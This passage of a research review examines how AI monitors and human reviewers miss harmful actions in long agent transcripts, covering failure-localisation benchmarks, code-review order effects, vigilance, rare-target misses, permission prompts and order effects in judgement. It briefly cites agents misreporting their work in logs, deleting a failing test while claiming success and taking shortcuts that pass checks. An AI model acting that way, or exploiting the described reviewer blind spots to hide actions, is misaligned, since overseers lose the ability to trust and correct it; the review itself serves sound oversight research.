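Average accuracy across the seven models declined smoothly, but no individual model's did. Short-session scores didn't predict which two models would fail, so a developer has to test each monitor at the lengths it will actually read. Xu always kept the data in the middle, so the experiment can't show whether those two models would have done better with it at the start or end.

In Martin and Roger's study, each harmful action took up a short stretch of the transcript, but harm can also be spread over several steps. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a monitor that checked real conversations with a food-ordering agent in South-East Asia. The monitor caught fewer than a quarter of the systematic problems that people had confirmed by reading the transcripts, and it did worse the more a problem depended on connecting different turns. Its instructions covered only the customer's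 intent, the brand's tone and personalisation, so some problems may have fallen outside what it was told to judge.

### Locating the faulty step

In another group of tests, the model is told that a run failed and has to name the earliest step that, if corrected, would have led to success. This is easier than monitoring because the model doesn't have to work out whether there was an error, but harder because an answer usually counts only if it names the exact step.

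In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave this task to seven models, including the three that Martin and Roger tested. The table shows how often those three named the right step in seven sets of failed runs.

| Type of run | Average steps | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams of agents, generated automatically | 9 | 46.8% | 28.6% | 46.8% |
| Questions that need research | 29 | 34.7% | 20.4% | 30.6% |
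| Customer service | 29 | 45.3% | 41.5% | 52.5% |
| Teams of agents, designed by hand | 52 | 27.6% | 13.8% | 20.7% |
| Online shopping | 52 | 24.0% | 14.0% | 32.0% |
| Household tasks in a simulation | 60 | 10.0% | 11.0% | 19.0% |
| Large programming tasks | 120 | 17.4% | 10.5% | 17.4% |

Qi and colleagues grouped the runs by length and found that the existing methods scored between 35% and 50% on short runs but below 15% on long ones. *DeFA* (2026) showed a similar decline with a newer model, GLM-5.2, reaching 45.8% on runs of 11 to 32 steps from teams of agents but only 17.2% on runs of 33 to 130 steps.

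Part of this decline comes from the scoring. A random guess is right about 11% of the time in a nine-step run and less than 1% of the time in a 120-step run. Long runs also contain more competing errors. The 50 failed runs that Qi and colleagues examined closely averaged 7.6 errors each, of which only one counted as the answer. The agent had later repaired 62% of the others. People also found the long runs harder to label, and the annotators agreed less on the programming tasks than on customer service.

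Some apparent failures to notice an error could also come from the code that prepared the text, as with the shortened sessions of Tang and colleagues. Qi and colleagues truncated overlong transcripts when they prompted the models directly, so a model may never have received the faulty step. Making the same cuts in their own system lowered its accuracy by 21 points on average.

The position of the error matters too, but accuracy doesn't always dip in the middle as the human curve predicts. In *TrajAudit*, Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) tested a system on 102 failed programming runs with an average of 52 steps. The system named the right step in 19% to 26% of cases when the error came in the first fifth of the run, but in 54% to 57% when it came near the middle.

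The system, though, started from the error message instead of reading the transcript straight through. It hid the tool output of about 95% of steps and let a model choose which ones to open. Wang and colleagues suggest that early errors were hard to locate because they left no visible turning point. For example, an agent that misunderstands the task in its opening plan may then carry out the wrong plan flawlessly. The model tended to choose a later step, where the consequences showed, and 81% of its wrong answers were steps after the true error. Some of that imbalance is unavoidable, because an error near the start leaves few earlier steps to choose by mistake.

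Length did not clearly hurt this system. It was right in 46.7% of runs with 53 to 70 steps and 55.0% of longer runs. The groups were small, so the difference may be due to chance. Still, a model that can choose what to read may avoid some of the decline seen in the other tests.

Labels that cluster at one position can also distort a benchmark. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that a rule that always picks the last step, without using the transcript's content, was right 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of customer-service failures. In most of these runs the agent had given up, and the labelling convention marks the point where it did so, usually at the end. When the researchers replayed the runs, only 66 of 596 failures contained a step that made success impossible. On failures of that kind, the last-step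 rule did about as badly as guessing.

GPT-4o scored worse than this rule because it tended to name an earlier cause, while Wang and colleagues' system chose steps that were too late. The models may not have opposite biases, since the labels follow different conventions. Naagarajan and Streif therefore subtract the score of the best rule that ignores content from a model's score. On the automatically generated runs from teams of agents, GPT-4o's 30% is 14 points better than always naming the first step. On the hand-designed ones, its 17% is 5 points better than the best such rule, a difference that could be due to chance.

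In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models to label every step in 1,000 runs as correct, neutral or wrong. The best, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but identified the first error, or the absence of any error, in only 65.8% of runs. The models they examined most closely were biased toward calling steps correct, which would make a monitor miss errors at any position. The first error often came in the opening step of research tasks but later in customer service tasks. Averaging over both kinds of task would therefore mix the effect of position with the difficulty of the task. Martin and Roger avoided this problem by placing the same action at different positions.

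### Older and newer monitors

These results cover several generations of models. Xu's strongest monitors were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, both much older than the models Martin and Roger tested. Fan and colleagues' main tests included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. *DeFA* used GLM-5.2, which is newer than the GLM-5.1 that Qi and colleagues used.

No study found so far repeats Martin and Roger's length and position tests on successors to the three models they tested. Claude Mythos 5's near-perfect score on the easier version of GraphWalks suggests that newer models retrieve information from a million tokens much more reliably. But the GraphWalks prompt specifies the node to look for, so a high score doesn't show that the model would notice a harmful action that nobody had described to it.

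## What human reviewers look at and catch

A monitor processes every token of a transcript that fits in its context window. A person reviewing the same transcript chooses what to open, how long to spend on it and when to stop. Reviewers can therefore miss a harmful action because they skipped or skimmed it, even if they remember everything they read.

The best evidence on the effects of such choices comes from code review, where developers check a colleague's changes before adding them to a program. Like a transcript, the changes can be long and technical, come in a fixed order, and stay on screen while the reviewer judges them. Review tools such as GitHub list the changed files alphabetically, and many reviewers start at the top.

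### File order in code review

For *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan, Braz and colleagues collected 219,476 pull requests (proposed sets of changes) from 138 popular Java projects. Human reviewers had commented on about 27,000 of them. Files later in the list tended to receive fewer comments. The correlation between position and comments was −0.20, where −1 is a perfect decline and 0 is no relationship. The decline remained after the researchers accounted for the number of changed lines, the number of commenters and whether a file contained tests. Test files tend to come late in alphabetical order and attract few comments, so they could otherwise have produced the pattern.

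Comments are only a rough measure of what reviewers notice. For example, someone who sees the same problem in several files may mention it only in the first. The study therefore also included an experiment in which 106 people, most of them software developers, reviewed a change to five short files. The first and last files each contained a defect, and the order of the two defects was random.

One of the two defects was a corner case. The documentation promised a discount to customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but the code left out level 2. The other was a missing "break" statement, which made the program double the shipping cost to Britain.

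| Defect | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 people (61%) | 18 of 50 people (36%) |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 people (52%) | 24 of 56 people (43%) |

The odds of finding the corner-case defect were 64% lower when it was in the last file. Odds are the ratio of people who found the defect to people who didn't, so the detection rate fell by about two fifths. The smaller difference for the missing break could be due to chance.

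Fregnan and colleagues suggest that position matters more for defects that take effort to find. A developer can recognise a missing `break` by its pattern, but has to compare the code with its documentation to find the corner case. That would be a problem for transcript review, where an action may look harmful only to someone who compares it with the user's instructions. But the evidence for a difference between the defects is weak. Both were harder to find in the last file, and with about 50 people in each group, the difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance.

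The first file was visible on participants' screens for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. This difference fits the detection results, though participants weren't necessarily reading a file while it was visible. When the researchers revealed the defects afterwards, 73% of participants said that position had not affected their ability to find the corner case, which suggests that most were unaware of the bias and so unlikely to correct for it.

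### Larger studies of file order

In *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process*, Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues (2023) looked for the same pattern at JetBrains, where they work. They collected 51,566 code reviews for IntelliJ IDEA, the company's programming tool, of which 9,475 had enough files and comments to analyse. The correlation between file position and comments was −0.12, weaker than in the open-source projects but in the same direction.

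They also calculated where the commented files would have fallen in a random order. For each review, they divided one by the position of the first commented file, then averaged the results, so a higher value means that comments began nearer the top. The average was 0.54 for the alphabetical list and 0.49 for a random one. The difference could arise because reviewers pay more attention to files near the top, or because files with problems tend to have names early in the alphabet. Only the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, which placed the same files in different positions, separates the effect of position from that of content.

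In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) examined 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects to see whether file order also affects the quality of the finished software. They counted a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request to change it was a bug fix. By this measure, 56.7% of files in first position had a missed bug, compared with 61.5% of files in thirtieth.

The trend is in the expected direction, but it is very weak evidence that reviewers missed more in later files. The correlation between a file's position and later bug fixes was only 0.02. A later fix might concern an older bug or one that someone introduced after the review. More than half of all the files counted as having a missed bug, which suggests that the label is much too broad. Rahman and colleagues also did not control for each file's complexity. In their earlier survey of 1,355 developers, 57.6%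 said they don't follow the default file order.

Pull request size is also a problem, because files at late positions, such as the thirtieth, come only from large pull requests. The share of files with a later bug fix varied much more with size than with position. It was above 60% in pull requests of two or three files, 35% in those with ten, and above 59% in the largest. The small rise across positions could therefore come from the mix of pull request sizes at each position.

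More usefully, the study found that each additional file in a pull request lowered any given file's odds of receiving a comment by 8.7%. By that estimate, the odds for a file in a 20-file request are about a quarter of those in a five-file request. Reviewers spread their attention more thinly over longer material, wherever a file comes in the list.

### A decline without a recency effect

The curve for code review differs from Murdock's word-list curve, in which the last words had the largest advantage. Fregnan and colleagues found that the number of comments fell progressively from the first file to the last, with no rise at the end, in pull requests of different sizes. Their experiment had defects only in the first and last files, so it can't show whether there is also a dip in the middle. Bagirov and colleagues report a single correlation, which could hide a small rise at the end.

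Reviewers have the last file on the screen when they judge it, so they hardly need to remember it. If memory limited their performance, that file should be among the easiest to judge. Poor performance there suggests that reviewers pay less attention as they go on, which psychologists call attention decrement, or that they stop before the end. Fregnan and colleagues add that the earlier files may use up working memory, which would also produce a decline rather than a recency effect.

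The comment counts suggest that some reviewers stopped early and that those who continued examined later files less thoroughly. Later files were less likely to receive any comments, as one would expect if some reviewers never reached them. But even among files with at least one comment, the later ones had fewer, so early stopping is probably not the whole explanation.

For a transcript, this predicts that reviewers will catch less as they read on, whatever order they read the steps in. Someone who reads from the first step to the last would miss most near the end of the transcript, while someone who starts with the agent's closing message and works backward would miss most near the beginning. An experiment on transcript review would therefore have to record what people read and when, as well as where the harmful action was.

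### Attention during long tasks

Psychologists have studied declining attention since the Second World War, when radar operators began to miss submarines and aircraft after 30 to 45 minutes. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson et al., 2024) describes the classic experiment that followed, in which Norman Mackworth had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours. They had to report when it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, a decline researchers call the vigilance decrement.

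A transcript stays on the screen until the reader moves on, whereas a jump of the clock hand in Mackworth's task is over in a moment, so someone whose attention lapses has no second chance to see it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same contrast between Mackworth's task and medical screening, in which the image stays on the screen until the expert moves on.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues tested whether the decrement occurs in such work. They analysed the decisions of 360 experts who examined breast X-rays from more than a million women in the English screening programme. The experts set their own pace and took breaks when they wanted. Across 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, their cancer detection rate did not fall. They sped up from an average of 74 seconds per case to 55, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from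 4.7% to 3.2%. Nearly all of that reduction was in false alarms.

In part of the trial, two experts examined the same group of cases in opposite orders. Both became faster and recalled fewer women for further tests as they went on, so the pattern was not caused by easier cases coming last.

The researchers suggest that the experts' ability to recognise cancer stayed the same, while their threshold for recalling a woman rose. A higher threshold does little harm when experts start out very cautious, because they first stop flagging cases with minimal signs of cancer, but it can do more harm elsewhere. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a Norwegian study of 148 radiologists in which false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 cases, but detected cancers also fell by about 5%. A transcript reviewer who already rarely flags anything and grows more reluctant during the day might miss actions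 that would have seemed suspicious in the morning.

The screening results show that time on a task doesn't always reduce detection. But the developers in the code-review experiment, who could also set their own pace, still did worse on one defect in the last file. One possible reason is that screening experts have to record a decision for every woman, while someone reviewing code or reading a transcript can scroll past part of it without deciding anything. Screening experts also see separate cases of a familiar kind, whereas a late step in a transcript may make sense only in light of many earlier ones.

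### Missing what is rare

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets in laboratory searches where targets appear in 10% of trials or fewer. Trained radiologists and airport security officers are susceptible too.

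Most transcripts probably contain no harmful actions, and one harmful call in a run of 1,400 tool calls is only 0.07% of the total. The laboratory miss rates don't apply directly, because the steps of a run aren't separate trials. But a reviewer who has read hundreds of harmless steps has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too.

Researchers first explained the effect as a shift in people's decisions. When targets are rare, people become more willing to answer that nothing is there. Eye-tracking studies later found that people often don't look directly at the rare targets they miss, and sometimes look straight at one and still reject it.

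Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested another explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Sixty people searched 1,420 displays for a letter T of a particular colour among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had just been thinking about the search or something else.

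People missed more targets when the targets were rare, and were less accurate when their minds had wandered. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity. The evidence is correlational and relies on self-reports of mind wandering, so it doesn't prove that mind wandering caused the misses. If it did cause them, reviewers would be especially likely to miss things in a long, uneventful transcript, because monotony gives the mind more opportunity to wander.

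When harmful actions are rare, a reviewer is more likely to miss one wherever it appears in the transcript. This would add to any decline in detection over the course of reading, but rarity alone doesn't produce a serial position curve.

The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven attempted remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only one increased detection. It inserted short periods with frequent targets and told people whether their answers were right, but it also increased false alarms. An organisation could do something similar by planting harmful actions in some transcripts, but it would have to count the harmless runs that reviewers then flag by mistake.

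### Approving commands one at a time

Many people who use coding agents review actions as they happen, with the agent asking for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of such reviews with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

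This fits both the low-prevalence effect and a decline in attention. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so comparing early and late prompts means comparing different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who approved everything quickly from the start. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, with no code of their own to lose.

Anthropic was promoting an automated check as a replacement for these prompts. The check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline in longer sessions. The announcement gives no false-alarm rate for the check in this test, so the comparison with people is incomplete.

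In everyday use, people approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, which suggests that they don't simply approve whatever an agent shows them. The high approval rate for prompts doesn't in itself show carelessness, because most commands are safe. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they found a mistake.

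In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who reviewed an agent's actions through permission prompts caught far more. They stopped about 60% of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done, approving 96 of 238. Each participant faced seven such actions instead of one. The low-prevalence effect predicts this higher detection rate, but the two studies also differed in their tasks and in what counted as a bad action.

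### Checking an agent's finished work

Even simple tasks can produce long transcripts for a reviewer to read. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe a team of five agents that answered one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. To check how the agents reached the answer, a person would have had to read 90 messages containing 7,230 words.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people do this kind of checking, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants used Magentic-UI, in which an agent browses the web and leaves a record of its plan, actions, summaries and screenshots. None of the studies varied where in the record an error occurred, so they can't show whether people miss more errors at the beginning, middle or end.

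In the first study, participants gave the agent several tasks at once and could intervene while it worked. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common reason, in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. In another task, the agent wrote in its log that it had added three items to a food order when it had added only two, and the participant believed the log.

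Four participants concentrated on the final answer instead of the record, and another four looked further only if something in the answer seemed wrong. In code review, by contrast, many people start with the first file. If reviewers of long transcripts also start at the end, declining attention would affect their reading of the early steps most. They may never open those steps if the final answer looks plausible.

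The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. Participants had to decide whether the agent's answer was correct, and could still open the full record.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Written summary with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
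| Checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

The flowchart did worst because it made the agent's approach look sensible. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the steps seemed reasonable, but a sensible plan can contain a badly executed step. The checklist directed participants to the requirements the answer had to meet. However, each display was used with different tasks, and the percentages for wrong answers are based on only 23 judgements per display. Participants also spent the most time with the checklist, which may explain some of its advantage.

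For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full record. Selecting a requirement or assumption took the participant to the relevant text and screenshot. Each participant judged four answers with this display and four with the original one, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. When participants caught an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the original. With so few people, even this difference could be due to chance.

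Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The whole gain came from their judgments of correct answers, because they wrongly rejected two with the old display and none with the new one. The new display therefore seems to have helped people reach the evidence faster without helping them recognise more errors.

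The new display also made participants more confident in their mistakes. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old. The researchers had written the checklist by hand but based it on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick beside that requirement. A reviewer who followed the links would then see the same evidence that had misled the agent.

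Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. They had no easy way to see what the agent had failed to look for. The comparison may understate the benefit of the new display because participants could use a web browser, and many did the task themselves. Few reviewers could do that with a run that took an agent many hours.

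A correct answer can also hide a faulty process. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that asked an agent to calculate the average speed of a group of fruit flies with a light on and off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result passed the laboratory's automatic check. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had worked.

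## What human reviewers remember and conclude

Theories of memory should apply most directly when a reviewer has finished reading a transcript and must judge the run, because the verdict depends partly on what the reviewer can still recall. But those theories rest mostly on experiments with lists of unrelated words, while the steps of an agent's run build on each other. The order of good and bad evidence can also affect the reviewer's overall opinion, even if the reviewer remembers all of it.

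### Memory for stories

In 1957 the psychologists James Deese and Roger Kaufman compared recall of unrelated words with recall of connected prose. People tended to recall the last of the unrelated words first, a result that Cortis Mack and colleagues cite as standard. When recalling prose, they began at the start and worked forward, and they remembered the opening statements best.

More recent research suggests that a clause's position in a story matters less than its content. *Large-scale study of human memory for meaningful narratives* (Georgiou, Can and colleagues, 2023) tested memory for eight first-person stories of 18 to 130 clauses. About 200 people read each story, then half retold it and half took a recognition test. GPT-4 checked which clauses each retelling contained, and its results correlated at 0.94 with the average of three human scorers.

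The recall curves for stories showed no primacy effect, and well-remembered clauses appeared at every position. People mostly recalled the clauses closest in meaning to the story as a whole, as measured with a language model's numerical representations of the text. The correlation between this closeness and recall was 0.80 in a story of 19 clauses and 0.58 in one of 32, and it tended to be weaker in longer stories. Because the clauses of a coherent story have to stay in order, the study can't separate position from content as cleanly as Murdock's did, and a dull opening could hide a small primacy effect.

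This suggests that a reviewer will remember the steps in a transcript that advance the main task and forget the side steps, wherever they occur. That is a problem if an agent building a website also copies a password file. However, the isolation effect should make such a step easier to remember, because it is unlike the steps around it. Whether the reviewer remembers it probably depends on whether they notice at the time that it is odd.

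People also recalled roughly the same share of a story however long it was, whereas Murdock's participants recalled a much smaller share of longer lists. Part of this result comes from generous scoring, because one summarising sentence could count as recall of several clauses. In retelling the longest story, people wrote only about three quarters as many clauses as GPT-4 credited them with recalling. A reviewer may likewise remember the summary that the agent "fixed the failing tests" but forget that it deleted one of them to do so.

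Recognition was much less sensitive to a clause's importance. People identified the most often recalled clauses only slightly better than the least often recalled ones, with a difference of less than 15 percentage points. To correct for guessing, Georgiou and colleagues mixed in invented clauses that would have fitted the story, and estimated the share of clauses that people really remembered as

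$$\text{share remembered} = \frac{h - f}{1 - f}$$

Here *h* is the share of real clauses that people accepted and *f* is the share of invented ones. If a reviewer accepts 80% of the real steps and 20% of the invented ones, the estimate is 75%. Reviewers may therefore know much more about a run than they can report unprompted, and showing them a list of steps could help them recall some of it.

The researchers also shuffled the clauses of some stories. Recall fell sharply, but recognition hardly changed. People retold the shuffled stories in an order closer to the original than to the one they had read, so they seem to have rebuilt a sensible sequence. A reviewer of a confusing transcript could similarly remember that the agent asked for permission before deleting the files, when it actually asked afterwards.

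### Events and their order

People usually recall a coherent story in order without being asked to. In *Predicting memory from the network structure of naturalistic events*, participants watched ten short films and then described them freely. They recalled 78% of the events in each film they remembered, and the correlation between the order of events within a film and the order of recall was 0.97. For the order of the films themselves, the correlation was only 0.52. The tendency to recall in order is also much weaker for word lists, presumably because one word rarely leads to the next.

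For *The "Naturalistic Free Recall" dataset*, Raccah, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected spoken retellings of four stories from 229 people, each of whom heard two stories of roughly 8 to 13 minutes. People most often began with the first event and moved forward, but the instructions encouraged them to keep to the order of the story, so this is weaker evidence of a natural tendency. Recall also varied widely between events. In each story, 31% to 44% of the events were recalled significantly more often than that story's average event.

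These studies count events because people seem to divide continuous experience into them. Georgiou and colleagues cite research in which an event in a text covers around ten clauses, and other research in which people who divided a film more like everyone else did also remembered it better. If reviewers divide a transcript into events too, they could remember "the agent set up the database" as one item covering forty tool calls, with no separate memory of a harmful call among them.

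Even a 130-clause story is far shorter than a long transcript. *Evaluating Models of Naturalistic Episodic Memory* (Pink, Saxena and Toneva, 2025) used a text of more realistic length, Agatha Christie's novel *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, which has nearly 70,000 words. The data came from 97 people who had finished the novel within the previous 30 days. These readers saw pairs of 50-word passages and judged which came earlier in the book. They made 990 judgements on 296 pairs, whose passages were 12 to about 34,000 words apart.

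The researchers gave the same pairs to Llama 3.1 8B with the full novel in its context window. They tested each pair in both orders, so that a preference for the passage shown first would cancel out. The model was about as accurate as the readers across the range of distances, and both fell well short of perfect.

The similar scores reflect very different abilities, because the readers relied on memories up to a month old while the model had every word available. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and a current one might do far better. The study compared pairs by the distance between them rather than by their place in the book, so it doesn't show whether the readers or the model did worse in the middle.

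EM-LLM, a modified version of the same model, did not match people at all. It divides a text into episodes at surprising points and retrieves some of them when needed, an idea borrowed from human memory. It performed at chance on the full novel even when it had retrieved the right episodes, probably because they carried no information about when they occurred.

In a safety review, whether an action was allowed can depend on the order of events. A deletion may be fine if the user had already approved it, but a violation if the approval came later. Since people make many mistakes about the order of passages in a novel they have read, a reviewer should check the sequence in the transcript instead of trusting memory.

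### How an opinion changes with each new item

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published the belief-adjustment model in 1992 to explain why the order of evidence affects people's conclusions. In the model, a person starts with an opinion and shifts it with each new item. The size of the shift depends on the strength of the item and on how much room the opinion has to move. For a reviewer's trust in an agent, *T*, on a scale from 0 to 1, the rule is

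$$T_{new} = T + b\,(1-T)\,s \quad \text{after good evidence}$$

$$T_{new} = T - a\,T\,s \quad \text{after bad evidence}$$

The strength of the evidence, *s*, also runs from 0 to 1. The person's sensitivity is *b* for good evidence and *a* for bad evidence, and both are 1 at full sensitivity. Suppose trust starts at 0.5 and the reviewer sees one good and one bad item, each with a strength of 0.6.

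| Order | Trust at the start | After the first item | After the second item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, then bad | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Bad, then good | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.68 |

The same evidence leaves the reviewer distrustful in one case and fairly trusting in the other. The last item has more influence because of a contrast effect, in which bad news lowers trust more when trust is high and good news raises it more when trust is low. In this version of the model, the gap between the two outcomes is the product of the two strengths and the two sensitivities, whatever the starting level of trust. Here it is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. Two items with strengths of 0.2 would produce a gap of only 0.04.

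If both items are good, the order has no effect, because each one removes a fixed share of the remaining distrust. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, likewise predict strong recency in financial decisions when the evidence conflicts and no order effect when it is consistent.

The rule becomes more worrying with a longer series. Suppose an agent does something bad (strength 0.6) and then completes ten routine steps that each slightly reassure the reviewer (strength 0.1). Trust falls from 0.5 to 0.2, then climbs to 0.72. If the ten routine steps come first and the bad action last, trust ends at 0.33. In the first case, the reviewer could remember the bad action perfectly and still have a good opinion of the run.

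Hogarth and Einhorn did not predict recency everywhere. The outcome for conflicting evidence depends on three features of the task.

| Series of evidence | Opinion given after every item | One opinion at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Short, with simple items | Recency | Primacy |
| Short, with complex items | Recency | Recency |
| Long | A shift toward primacy | A shift toward primacy |

When people give only one opinion at the end, they may form a first impression and then make a single adjustment for everything else, which produces primacy. Complex items are too hard to hold in memory until the end, so people update their opinion as they go, even if nobody asks them to. In a long series they become less sensitive to new evidence, because they tire or their opinion has hardened. Hogarth and Einhorn counted a series of up to about a dozen items as short and one of 17 or more as long. People may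 also switch strategies during a task. *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience* suggests this of its participants, who made repeated risky decisions.

In a long transcript of complex steps, the complexity favours step-by-step updating and therefore recency, while the length favours primacy. The model doesn't establish which effect is stronger over hundreds of steps, so it doesn't prove that reviewers will overweight the end of a transcript.

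Other rules can also produce recency. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* describes people who see a series of coloured beads and estimate which of two hidden boxes they come from. The order of the beads wouldn't change an ideal reasoner's answer, but if a person gives too little weight to their existing opinion at every update, early beads gradually lose influence. If each update kept 90% of the previous opinion, measured in log odds, a bead would have 12% of its original influence after 20 more beads.

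### Evidence that falls short of expectations

Under the simple rule, any good evidence increases trust, but a weak argument can make people more suspicious. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) tested this with 723 people. Each participant judged whether five hidden sticks were longer than five inches on average. A contestant who could see all the sticks revealed one of them. The contestant would win a reward if the participant answered "longer" (or "shorter", in other trials).

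Beforehand, 67% of participants expected a contestant to show the strongest evidence first. When these participants saw a stick that only slightly favoured the contestant's side, their belief in that side fell to 35 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The others stayed at 50. The first group seem to have reasoned that a contestant with better evidence would have shown it.

If a reviewer thinks the agent wants approval, the agent's closing message resembles the contestant's stick, and "The main tests pass" may make the reviewer wonder about the other tests. A reviewer who takes the message as a neutral report would trust the run more. The closing message could therefore have a large effect in either direction, and a model based only on recency wouldn't predict which.

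### Auditors, jurors and judges

Auditors do work much like a reviewer's, since they examine a series of documents and decide whether a company's accounts are sound. Researchers have applied the belief-adjustment model to accounting so often that a review, *Belief Revision in Accounting* (2005), covers only those studies. An early one, *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990), reported recency effects among auditors.

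*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested the model's more detailed predictions. It found recency when the evidence conflicted, and the effect was stronger when the good and bad items were further apart in value, as the product rule above implies. Recency remained even after training designed to help people understand the task.

Experience doesn't necessarily protect reviewers from order effects. In Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts's *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, the order of information influenced experienced tax professionals but not inexperienced ones, who were influenced instead by what the client wanted. An organisation that relies on senior reviewers may therefore reduce bias towards the client's wishes but increase bias from the order of information.

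*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) compared people and two language models on six simplified Polish criminal cases. Each case had one part that suggested guilt and one that suggested innocence. The human data came from an earlier experiment in which 120 judges, prosecutors, defence attorneys and lay people gave 715 final ratings of guilt on a scale of 1 to 10. Some participants rated guilt only at the end, while others also rated it after the first part.

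People gave higher guilt ratings when the incriminating part came last. Order had a clear but not dominant effect, explaining roughly 7% of the variation left over by the other factors. The last part influenced people even more when they also gave a rating partway through. This fits the belief-adjustment model, in which complex evidence produces a recency effect whether people judge it once at the end or after each part, and separate judgements encourage that effect.

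GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 showed recency too. The published test statistics imply that reversing the order moved GPT-4o's average rating by about 1.6 points and GPT-5.2's by about 0.4. The human effect was closer to GPT-4o's. The cases were too short for either model to have had trouble finding the evidence, so a monitor's verdict can show recency even when the monitor has no problem with retrieval.

Instructions to be careful had mixed results. Telling GPT-4o to take its time and reason thoroughly reduced the effect by about 0.3 points, but telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating roughly doubled it. Neither model wrote out its reasoning in this test, and both are now old, so current monitors with extended reasoning may behave differently.

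An early verdict can also have the opposite effect. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes a study in which students played jurors and gave a tentative verdict partway through. That verdict influenced their final one, which is a form of primacy. The difference may arise because a verdict of innocent or guilty commits a person more than a number on a scale does. Reviewers who have to mark a run "safe so far" might be slower to change their minds than reviewers who give it a score.

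### When memory and judgement diverge

If people base their conclusions on the items they remember, the serial position curve should predict their verdicts. Some legal research supports this. Bessis and colleagues describe an experiment by Costabile and Klein in which incriminating evidence led to more guilty verdicts when it came late, apparently because jurors could remember it more easily.

In *Learning about causal relations that change over time*, Rottman and Zhang (2025) measured memory and judgement in the same people and found that the two diverged. The 186 participants imagined taking a medicine and learned whether it caused a side effect. They saw 24 events, each of which showed a picture of a different place, such as a flower shop, and whether they had taken the medicine and had the side effect. Every participant did the task twice, once with events about 15 seconds apart and once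 with one event a day for 24 days.

In half of the events, the side effect occurred one time in six with or without the medicine. In the other half, the side effect occurred five times in six with the medicine and one time in six without it. Some participants saw the half in which the medicine had an effect first, and others saw it last. Afterwards they judged the medicine's effect in several ways, and then tried to recall what had happened at each place and on which day.

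| | Events seconds apart | One event a day |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of what happened at each place | Primacy, no clear recency | Neither |
| Memory of when each event happened | Primacy and recency | Both, but weaker |
| Judgement of the medicine | No order effect | Recency on four of five measures |

In the fast version, people remembered the first event especially well but gave it no extra weight in their judgements. In the slow version, they remembered the start, middle and end equally poorly, yet gave the later events more weight in their judgements. They did so even when the question explicitly asked for an average over all 24 days. Telling reviewers to weigh the whole run equally may therefore not be enough to make them do it.

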